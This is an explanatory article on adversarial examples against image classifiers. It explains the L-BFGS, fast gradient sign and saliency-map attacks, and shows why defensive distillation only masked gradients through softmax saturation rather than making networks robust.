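# Defensive distillation and feature squeezing: how two defences against adversarial examples work, and why they failed

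## What is an adversarial example, and what would a defence have to do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. An attacker then adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the picture a gibbon, with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They produced adversarial examples from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white.

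Adversarial examples matter wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) mentions malware that slips past a scanner after small edits, and a cheque whose digits a bank's software reads as a larger sum. The paper introduced defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened answers. Feature squeezing, introduced in 2017, strips fine detail from an image and checks whether the network's answer changes. The papers that introduced these defences reported near-complete success against existing attacks, but each defence failed once researchers built attacks with it in mind. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), defensive distillation was the state of the art when it appeared and was broken within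 a year.

### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list $x$ of 784 intensities, each between 0 and 1; a colour picture has three numbers per pixel. The layers of the network turn this list into one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

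$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, and networks in ordinary use have $T=1$. Suppose a network with three classes computes the logits 4, 2 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At $T=10$ they are 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269, and at $T=100$ each is close to one third. Temperatures below 1 concentrate the probability on the top class, which at $T=0.1$ gets all but about two billionths. The order of the classes never changes, so the label $C(x)$, the class with the highest probability, is the same at every temperature. But the temperature changes how strongly the probabilities respond to a small shift in the logits, and defensive distillation relies on this.

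An attacker needs to know how the output responds to each pixel. The derivative $\partial F(x)_i/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the probability of class $i$ changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter, and the list of these rates over all pixels is the gradient. A training algorithm computes a loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong, differentiates it with respect to the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker uses the same calculus to change the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

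Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, show how steep such a function can be. They trained a toy network with two inputs to compute the logical AND, so that the output should be 1 only if both inputs round to 1. For the input (1, 0.37) the output is 0.11, which is right. For (1, 0.43) the output should still be near 0, but it is 0.95. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply in this region and is small wherever either input is near 0, so an attacker can compute it to find where a small change to the input will greatly change the output.

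Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. A standard network gets more than 99% of them right.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and aeroplanes. It is considerably harder than MNIST.
- ImageNet: large photographs in 1,000 classes. One common network for it takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers each.

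### The attacker's problem

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the attacker's task as a minimisation. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class $t$, find the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \mathcal{D}(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta)=t \text{ and } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance measure and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps the result a valid image, since no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. This is a targeted attack, in which the attacker must produce one chosen wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, which makes it easier and sometimes trivial. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues remark that an attack that confuses the two is easy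 and fairly harmless.

The size of a change to an image depends on how we measure distance. Suppose one attacker brightens all nine pixels of a three-by-three image by 0.1, and another brightens a single pixel by 0.3.

| Distance | Nine pixels by 0.1 | One pixel by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| L0: the number of changed pixels | 9 | 1 |
| L2: the square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
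| L-infinity: the largest change to any one pixel | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The two changes are equally large under L2. Under L0 the single bright pixel is a much smaller change than the other, but under L-infinity it is three times as large. An experimenter therefore has to state which distance measure is used, along with the perturbation budget, which is the largest distance from the original that the attacker is allowed.

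None of these distances measures similarity as people perceive it. Researchers use them on the assumption that a small enough change does not alter the true class. In their paper on attacks, Papernot and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 349 online participants. People identified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly and about 90% when up to 14.29% of the pixels were changed. Beyond that threshold, they got 71% right. The assumption therefore holds for digits only up to a point, and an attack that goes past it doesn't show that the network was fooled, because the digit itself may have changed.

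### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists three ways to attack under that restriction: using the scores the model returns, using only its final decision, or transferring adversarial examples made on another model.

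Transfer attacks work because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others. Szegedy and colleagues made examples for each of six MNIST networks and fed them to the other five. The receiving network misclassified between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. An attacker who cannot see a model can train a similar one as a substitute, use full knowledge of the substitute to make adversarial examples, and submit them to the original. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection, though how weak varies a good deal.

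An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. A static attack does not take the defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified, with the attacker exploiting knowledge of it. An attacker may also have partial knowledge, such as knowing that a detector guards the network and how it was trained, without having the detector itself.

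Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that static attacks are of very limited use as evidence that a defence works. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it is public except a key that the owner can easily replace. By that standard, a defence must withstand attackers who know how it works.

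### The attacks of 2015

A defender in 2015 had three main attacks to test against: L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack.

L-BFGS is the attack from the 2013 paper. The condition "the label is $t$" is all or nothing, which makes it hard to optimise, so Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss that shrinks as the output approaches class $t$. In the usual notation the attacker minimises

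$$c \cdot \|\delta\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_t(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

A large $c$ keeps the image near the original, and a small $c$ favours the target class. The attacker solves the problem for many values of $c$ and keeps the closest image that the network labels $t$. The attack is named after its optimiser, limited-memory Broyden-Fletcher-Goldfarb-Shanno, which follows the gradient of the whole expression over many steps. It is slow, but its changes are small in L2. On MNIST, distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size, since random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left accuracy at 51%.

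Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave up closeness for speed. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(x, y)\right)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. For each pixel the attacker finds out only whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. The L-infinity distance is at most $\epsilon$. This is the untargeted form. For a targeted attack one takes the loss for the class $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

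Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why such a crude step can work. If the attacker shifts each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. The effect on the sum therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $m = 0.05$ and the 784 pixels of MNIST, the sum rises by about 3.9, nearly twice the gap between the top two logits in the example above. Random noise raises the sum as often as it lowers it, so its effect averages out to zero. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train.

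The experiments support the argument. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper one misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The panda image needed an $\epsilon$ of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. A later variant, the basic iterative method, takes many smaller steps and clips the total change to $\epsilon$.

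The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA, changes few pixels but changes them by a large amount, so it suits the L0 distance. Papernot and colleagues introduced it in the paper with the toy AND network. The Jacobian is the full table of derivatives, one for each combination of a class and a pixel. To reach a target class, the attacker

1. computes the Jacobian at the current image;
2. adds up, for every pair of pixels, the derivatives of the target class (call the sum $\alpha$) and the derivatives of all the other classes ($\beta$);
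3. keeps only pairs with $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta < 0$, so that brightening them raises the target and lowers the rest, and picks the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$;
4. sets both pixels to full brightness and starts again, until the network outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

The attack uses pairs because few single pixels meet both conditions. Suppose one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and another has derivatives of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$.

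Papernot and colleagues tried to get each of 30,000 MNIST digits misclassified as every possible wrong class, which took 270,000 attempts, while changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. They succeeded 97.10% of the time, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or 32 out of 784. In a smaller run, where they darkened pixels instead of brightening them, the success rate fell to 64.7%. The search is greedy and never reverses a choice, so it may not find the smallest set of pixels that would work.

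All three attacks depend on a gradient. In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues describe the fast gradient sign method and JSMA as the same two steps: use derivatives to estimate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, then decide which pixels to change and by how much. The L-BFGS optimiser also needs the gradient of the loss. A defence can therefore stop all three attacks by moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs, or by leaving them in place and making the gradient useless for finding them. The second approach, called gradient masking, is a poor substitute for robustness because an attacker can estimate the gradient from queries, use a different loss, or make the examples on a substitute model.

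### What a defence has to do

Defences fall into three kinds. The first changes how the model is trained. Examples are defensive distillation and adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training. The second transforms the input before it reaches the classifier, for instance by smoothing the image or rounding its pixel values, in the hope that removing detail also removes the attacker's change. The third uses a detector to flag or reject inputs that appear adversarial. Feature squeezing combines the second and third kinds, since it transforms the input in order to detect adversarial examples.

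The idea of detecting adversarial examples dates back to JSMA. Papernot and colleagues noticed that in their MNIST experiments the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in adversarial images than in clean ones, though they saw no reason to expect the same elsewhere. Detection became popular later, largely because other defences had worked poorly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, observed that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and that recent proposals were designed to reject them instead.

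A defence has to keep the network accurate as well as stop attacks, because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. In the distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues therefore ask that a defence preserve accuracy on ordinary images, change the architecture little, add little to the running time, and work against adversarial examples fairly close to the training data. A detector should also reject few clean images by mistake.

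### How much a failed attack proves

Papernot and colleagues define a network's robustness as the average, over natural images, of the smallest change that produces a wrong class. For most networks nobody can compute this exactly, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 2 from an image, the smallest change for that image is at most 2. Averaging such distances over many images gives an upper bound on robustness for those images. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. A failed attack does not prove this, because an adversarial example may exist where the attack did not search.

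Suppose a network labels 100 test images correctly, and an attack with a fixed budget fools it on 5 of them. The measured robust accuracy, the share still correct under the strongest attack tried, is 95%. The true robust accuracy is at most 95%, and a better attack may lower the measured figure to zero. If someone proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget for 40 of the images, the true figure is at least 40%.

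The usefulness of an upper bound thus depends on the strength of the attack behind it. Carlini and colleagues advise against using the fast gradient sign method alone. They point out that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of networks, not to serve as a strong test, and that several defences stop it almost perfectly.

Proofs of robustness avoid this problem but have others. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that every attempt so far had needed approximations. By 2019 researchers could certify some robustness even on ImageNet, but only against small changes. Carlini and colleagues judged that the best defences without proofs were often estimated to be orders of magnitude more robust. A proof also covers only the images it has been carried out for, so it gives no guarantee for new ones.

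## How does defensive distillation work, and why did it seem to succeed?

Papernot and colleagues built defensive distillation from distillation, an existing technique for compressing large models. The defence has no proof of robustness. They supported it with two arguments about training and with experiments in which an attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45%.

### Ordinary distillation

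Training several networks and averaging their answers often improves accuracy, but running them all on every input takes a lot of computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) described a way to transfer most of the benefit to one small network. The large network, or group of networks, is the teacher, and the small network is the student. The student learns to reproduce the probabilities the teacher assigns to each class, which are called soft labels. An ordinary, or hard, label assigns 1 to the correct class and 0 to all the others.

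Soft labels contain more information than hard labels because the probabilities of the wrong classes show which classes resemble each other. For a picture of a BMW, a good network gives "garbage truck" a very small probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot".

A well-trained network is usually so confident that these differences hardly affect the student's training. For one handwritten 2, the teacher might give 3 a probability of one in a million and 7 a probability of one in a billion, and numbers that close to zero barely change the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore raise the temperature. At $T=20$, if these were the only three classes, the teacher would give the same image probabilities of about 0.54 for 2, 0.27 for 3 and 0.19 for 7. The student trains at the same high temperature and then runs at $T=1$.

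On the MNIST test set, a large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at $T=20$, it made 74. In another test, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

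Soft labels can also reduce overfitting, where a network fits the peculiarities of its training data and does worse on new data. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on 3% of the available data. Its accuracy on test data was 44.5% with hard labels and 57.0% with soft labels, compared with 58.9% for a network trained on all the data. But the teacher that produced the soft labels had also trained on all the data, so its labels carried information that the student's 3% did not contain.

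### The defensive procedure

Papernot and colleagues kept the soft labels and the high temperature but gave up the compression, so that both networks have the same architecture. The defender

1. trains a network $F$ on the original images and hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$;
2. runs $F$ on the training images, still at $T$, and records its probabilities;
3. trains a second network $F^d$ on the same images at the same temperature, with the recorded probabilities as labels;
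4. discards $F$, sets the temperature of $F^d$ to 1 and uses it to classify new images.

The main extra work in defensive distillation is a second round of training. The method needs no adversarial examples and no change to the architecture, and the finished classifier runs as fast as before. It requires a model whose output has a temperature, such as a network with a softmax, and the original paper lists this requirement as a limitation.

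When Papernot and colleagues presented defensive distillation at a security conference in May 2016, they gave two intuitions for it: soft labels constrain the training, and a high temperature reduces the derivatives in the Jacobian.

### The argument from soft labels

Training on hard labels minimises $-\log F(x)_t$, where $t$ is the correct class, averaged over the training images. This loss keeps falling as the probability of $t$ approaches 1, so training pushes all the other probabilities towards 0. Papernot and colleagues argue that this makes the network overconfident, even about an image that shares features with several classes. They give the example of a 7 so badly written that it looks like a 1, for which the first network outputs 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. The second network minimises

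$$-\sum_i F(x)_i \log F^d(x)_i .$$

Suppose the network's probability for 7 rises from 0.6 to 0.99 and its probability for 1 falls from 0.4 to 0.01. The loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.01 under the hard label but rise from 0.67 to 1.85 under the soft label, so training on the soft label discourages the confident answer. The authors expect a network trained on soft labels to fit its training data less tightly and to change its output more gradually around each training image.

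Whether this should help depends on what causes adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner link the argument to the idea that adversarial examples lie in "blind spots" of a highly non-linear network, which less overfitting might remove. If Goodfellow and colleagues are right that the near-linearity of networks causes them, there is little reason to expect the same benefit. Papernot and colleagues remark that adversarial examples "are not a traditional overfitting problem", and that standard remedies for overfitting either fail against them or seriously harm accuracy. Their argument therefore holds only if soft labels do something that those remedies do not.

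Papernot and colleagues look for support in learning theory. A learning rule is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the resulting model on any input. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a stable rule generalises to new data if its training error also approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows. Papernot and colleagues argue that distillation is stable because, at a suitable temperature, two training sets that differ in one image lead to nearly the same soft labels. They concede that this is not a strict proof, because nobody can guarantee that training a deep network finds the best solution. The theorem also concerns new inputs from the same source as the training data, and adversarial examples need not resemble anything from that source.

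Another difficulty is that the soft-label loss is lowest when $F^d(x) = F(x)$. The loss equals the entropy of the first network's output, which the second training cannot change, plus a measure of the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is zero only when they agree. Ideal training would therefore reproduce the first network. Papernot and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the second network behaves better because real training is only approximate and uses a limited number of images.

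In Hinton and colleagues' experiments, the student gained because the teacher was larger or had seen more data. In defensive distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture and training data, so it is much less clear what the student gains. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recounts that later researchers used distillation to transfer robustness from a teacher that had gained it through adversarial training. The teacher in defensive distillation is not trained this way.

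### The argument from temperature

The second argument concerns the derivatives that attackers use. The softmax gives class $i$ the probability $F_i = e^{z_i/T}/g$, where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $g = \sum_l e^{z_l/T}$.

The quotient rule gives the derivative with respect to pixel $j$:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{g^2}\left(g\,\frac{\partial e^{z_i/T}}{\partial x_j} - e^{z_i/T}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

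Differentiating $e^{z_i/T}$ produces a factor $1/T$, and so does differentiating each term of $g$. Collecting the terms gives

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T} \sum_l F_l \, \frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial x_j}.$$

The fraction inside the sum is how much faster the pixel raises the logit of class $i$ than the logit of class $l$. The temperature enters through the factor $1/T$ and through the probabilities.

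If brightening a pixel raises the first of the earlier logits 4, 2 and 0 at a rate of 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the formula reduces to $F_1(1-F_1)/T$. This is about 0.115 at $T=1$, 0.024 at $T=10$ and 0.0022 at $T=100$, so the probability is about fifty times less sensitive to the pixel at $T=100$ than at $T=1$.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature reduces the size of every derivative "for fixed values of the logits". Even with fixed logits, this holds only once the temperature is high compared with the gaps between them. If the logits were 20, 0 and 0, the derivative would be about four billionths at $T=1$ and 0.017 at $T=10$. At $T=1$ the first probability is so close to 1 that small changes in the logits hardly affect it.

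The finished network runs at $T=1$, where the factor $1/T$ no longer reduces its sensitivity. Papernot et al. reply that resetting the temperature changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes, so the lower sensitivity learned at high temperature stays encoded in the weights. They call this an intuition that needs further formal analysis. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that training at temperature $T$ makes the logits about $T$ times larger, which cancels the division by $T$.

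### The experiment

Papernot and colleagues built one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Each has nine layers: four convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, two pooling layers, which shrink the result, two fully connected layers and a softmax layer. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of the test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%. They considered both figures comparable to the state of the art, in CIFAR-10's case among networks trained without extra, artificially varied images.

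They attacked both networks with JSMA, a saliency map attack that four of the five authors had helped invent. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset and tried to turn every image into each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it had not reached its target class after changing 112 input features. A feature is one pixel in MNIST and one colour component of a pixel in CIFAR-10.

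The limit of 112 pixels comes from the study of human perception described above, since 112 is 14.29% of the 784 pixels in a digit image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the same limit allows an attacker to change only 3.6% of them. The study of digits does not justify such a low percentage for CIFAR-10 images.

In the paper that introduced JSMA, Papernot and colleagues differentiated the logits, because the softmax led to extreme derivatives that made the attack less accurate. When they attacked distilled networks, they differentiated the softmax probabilities instead, as they later told Carlini and Wagner.

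They repeated the attack for networks distilled at nine temperatures. The figures are the percentage of the 900 attempts that succeeded.

| Training temperature | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89 | 95.89 |
| 1 | 92.78 | 91 |
| 2 | 87.67 | 82.23 |
| 5 | 67 | 24.67 |
| 10 | 47.56 | 6.78 |
| 20 | 18.23 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 13.23 | 1.44 |
| 40 | 9.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 6.23 | 1.45 |
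| 100 | 5.11 | 0.45 |

On MNIST, most of the improvement comes between $T=2$ and $T=10$. Above $T=20$, the success rates differ by a few attempts, since 0.45% is 4 of 900 and 1.45% is 13. On CIFAR-10, the success rate falls more slowly and levels off near 5%.

At $T=1$ the procedure gave almost no protection. The defender still trains two networks, and the second still learns from the probabilities of the first, yet the attack succeeded on 91% of the MNIST attempts. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded slightly more often than against the undistilled network. The second round of training therefore cannot explain the results by itself, and the protection seems to have come from raising the temperature.

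It is harder to tell whether temperature works through softer labels or in some other way, because raising it changes the labels and the training of both networks at once. The MNIST network is so confident at $T=1$ that its soft labels must be nearly hard. The CIFAR-10 network is less confident; its highest probability reportedly averaged 0.72 at $T=1$, which left more than a quarter for the other nine classes. Even if those labels were informative, they did not stop the attack.

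The authors also suggest that the curves flatten because the probabilities are already almost even at high temperatures, so raising the temperature further can hardly change them. On CIFAR-10, the average highest probability was 0.14 at $T=20$ and 0.11 at $T=40$, while a completely even distribution over ten classes gives 0.1.

Distillation reduced accuracy only slightly. The MNIST network lost less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature and reached 99.05% at $T=20$. The CIFAR-10 network lost at most 1.37 points and improved at some temperatures, reaching 81.39% at $T=20$. The authors advise defenders to find the best temperature by experiment, and suggest $T=20$ for their MNIST network.

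### Gradients, confidence and changed features

Papernot and colleagues tested whether distillation had reduced the derivatives by computing their average size for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images without distillation, but for only 172 after distillation at $T=100$. The number of images with an average below $10^{-40}$ rose from 8 to 7,908. They describe this as a reduction by factors of more than $10^{30}$, and take it as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother.

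A reduction of that size is suspicious. The argument from temperature implies derivatives only around 100 times smaller at $T=100$, and only while the network runs at that temperature. The computations used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$ and rounds still smaller numbers to zero, so many of these derivatives were practically zero in the computation. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions a later version of the defence that addresses such numerical instabilities.

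Papernot and colleagues also measured the network's confidence. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they recorded the probability of the predicted class if the prediction was correct, and zero if it was wrong. The average rose from 71.85% at $T=1$ to 81.06% at $T=20$. Since the network at $T=20$ was right about 81.39% of the time, its correct predictions must have had an average probability of more than 99%. Papernot and colleagues welcomed this increase, but they had recommended soft labels as a remedy for overconfidence, and the network distilled at $T=20$ was far more confident than the one distilled at $T=1$.

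They also estimated robustness, as defined earlier, measuring distance as the share of changed features. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran JSMA towards all nine wrong classes and recorded the smallest number of changed features.

| | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.55% of features | 13.79% at $T=20$, rising to 14.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.39% of features | 2.56% at $T=50$ |

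For MNIST, this is an increase from about 12 pixels to about 110. According to the paper, people start to misread digits at around this level of distortion, so an attacker would gain little by changing more pixels.

But 110 pixels is also just below 112, the limit at which the attack gives up. When Papernot and colleagues averaged distortion over all attempts in the JSMA paper, they counted each failed attempt as having the maximum distortion. If they did the same here, the 14.08% figure means that the attack failed on nearly every image, which the success rates already showed, and does not measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

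### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a simpler way to soften labels, which needs neither a first network nor a temperature. The defender replaces the 1 for the correct class with 0.9 and gives every wrong class the same small value, which for ten classes is 0.01. Papernot and colleagues trained their MNIST network with such labels and found that JSMA still succeeded on 86% of attempts. They conclude that distillation's protection comes from the relative probabilities of the wrong classes, which smoothed labels lack.

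Label smoothing removes both the information about similar classes and the high temperature, so comparing it with distillation cannot show that the information explains distillation's apparent success. Distillation at $T=1$ keeps whatever information the first network's probabilities contain, and it did no better than label smoothing. Both results are consistent with the high temperature being responsible. A cleaner test would have combined smoothed labels with a high training temperature.

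David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, who had read an early version of the distillation paper, tested label smoothing independently. They found it gave partial protection against the fast gradient sign method. Papernot and colleagues suggest that label smoothing may be enough against a simple one-step attack but not against an iterative one such as JSMA.

### What the authors claimed, and the later tests

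The authors acknowledged that they had tested only one attack. They wrote that the defence could still be vulnerable to L-BFGS, the fast gradient sign method, or genetic algorithms, which search for adversarial inputs by repeated mutation and selection. They also recommended tests with other distance measures. Based on Warde-Farley and Goodfellow's results, they thought distillation would probably help against other attacks as well.

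They were bolder about attackers who know of the defence, writing that defensive distillation "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". They reasoned that existing attacks are designed to be approximately optimal whatever model they target, and they saw no clear way for an attacker to use the knowledge that a network had been distilled.

The premise is doubtful, because JSMA's greedy search can miss smaller changes, and the single step of the fast gradient sign method is even less likely to find the smallest one. The experiments also included no attempt to adapt either attack to a distilled network, so they could not show whether adaptation was possible.

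Distillation had less effect outside image classification. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) applied it to networks that detect malicious Android apps, using data from a collection of more than 120,000 apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. To keep each app working, the attacker could only add entries to a file that lists the app's properties, but still got up to 85% of malicious apps past an undefended network. Distillation lowered the rate, but Grosse and colleagues call the improvement "rather small". A malware detector has only two classes, so a soft label contains no information about which wrong classes resemble the right one. This may partly explain the small improvement, although the paper does not test it.

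Even so, the image results made a strong impression. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with three new attacks, but in the same paper they described it as "one of the only defenses giving strong security guarantees against adversarial examples" at the time.

In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel, two of the original authors, filled one of the gaps they had named by repeating the MNIST experiment with the fast gradient sign method. They used all 10,000 test images and $\epsilon = 0.3$. The attack fooled the undistilled network on 88.03% of the images. When they trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the attack's success rate fell as the temperature rose, to below 1.5% at $T=100$.

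The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly, whereas JSMA changes a few pixels a lot, so the result looks like independent support. But smaller derivatives alone cannot explain why the attack failed, because it uses only the sign of each derivative. Making every derivative even $10^{30}$ times smaller would leave the adversarial image unchanged, provided that the computer could still tell the derivatives from zero. Either distillation had changed the signs so that the step no longer led to a wrong class, or the derivatives had become zero and the attack had no direction to follow.

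## Why did defensive distillation fail?

Training at a high temperature made the logits so large that, at $T=1$, the softmax gave almost all the probability to one class. The gradients that existing attacks used then rounded to zero, but the adversarial examples stayed nearly as close to the original images as before. Carlini and Wagner showed this in July 2016, two months after the defence was presented at a conference, by slightly modifying the JSMA attack.

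### How the softmax saturates

In both rounds of training, the loss depends on the logits only through $Z/T$. Suppose a network trained at $T=1$ reaches a low loss on some image with the logits 5, 1 and 0. A network trained at $T=100$ needs the logits 500, 100 and 0 to reach the same loss, and training pushes its logits towards these values. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482, or 83 times as much, for one distilled at $T=100$.

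The defender then resets the temperature to 1, so the large logits enter the softmax undivided.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of the ordinary network | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Its probabilities | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Logits of the distilled network | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Its probabilities at $T=1$ | practically 1 | about $10^{-174}$ | about $10^{-217}$ |
| Its probabilities after division by 100 | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

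The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the two tiny probabilities as zero. The derivatives shrink too. If brightening a pixel raises the ordinary network's first logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the first probability rises at a rate of $F_1(1-F_1)$, or about 0.024. In the distilled network the logit rises 100 times faster, but $1-F_1$ is only about $10^{-174}$, so the derivative is about $10^{-172}$ and also rounds to zero.

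Saturation also explains the suspiciously small derivatives in the original experiments and the network's growing confidence at $T=20$. Probabilities fall exponentially as the gap between logits widens, and a gap of 92 produces a probability of about $10^{-40}$.

The loss has the same problem as the probabilities. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write its gradient for an image with correct class $y$ as

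$$\nabla_x \text{loss}(x,y) = -(1-F_y)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} F_i\, \nabla_x Z_i .$$

Once $F_y$ rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, every term in the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method then adds zero to each pixel and returns the original image. When JSMA uses the probabilities, it finds no pixel that appears to raise the target class's probability.

### Why larger logits give no protection

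Like a change of temperature, multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant $\alpha$ leaves their order unchanged, and this holds for every possible image:

$$\arg\max_i \alpha Z(x)_i = \arg\max_i Z(x)_i \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } \alpha > 0.$$

The boundaries between the classes therefore don't move, and the smallest change that fools the original network is also the smallest that fools the network with logits multiplied by $\alpha$. But a large enough $\alpha$ makes every gradient of the loss round to zero, so a gradient attack that succeeds on the original network can fail completely on the one with multiplied logits.

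Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 classifier from an unrelated defence. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, which takes many gradient steps and moves the image back within the perturbation budget after each one. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack sharply reduced the measured robust accuracy. Brendel and Bethge had already found a similar failure in a defence that deliberately saturated a network (*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, 2017). More than 98% of the saturated network's gradient entries were exactly zero, compared with none in the ordinary network. Calculating the gradient more stably made the fast gradient sign method work again.

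This kind of failure is called gradient masking. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, use the term for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, explains that a gradient may be useless because it is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. He adds that a defender can mask gradients unintentionally. Defensive distillation masked them as a by-product of training, though its inventors did want smaller derivatives.

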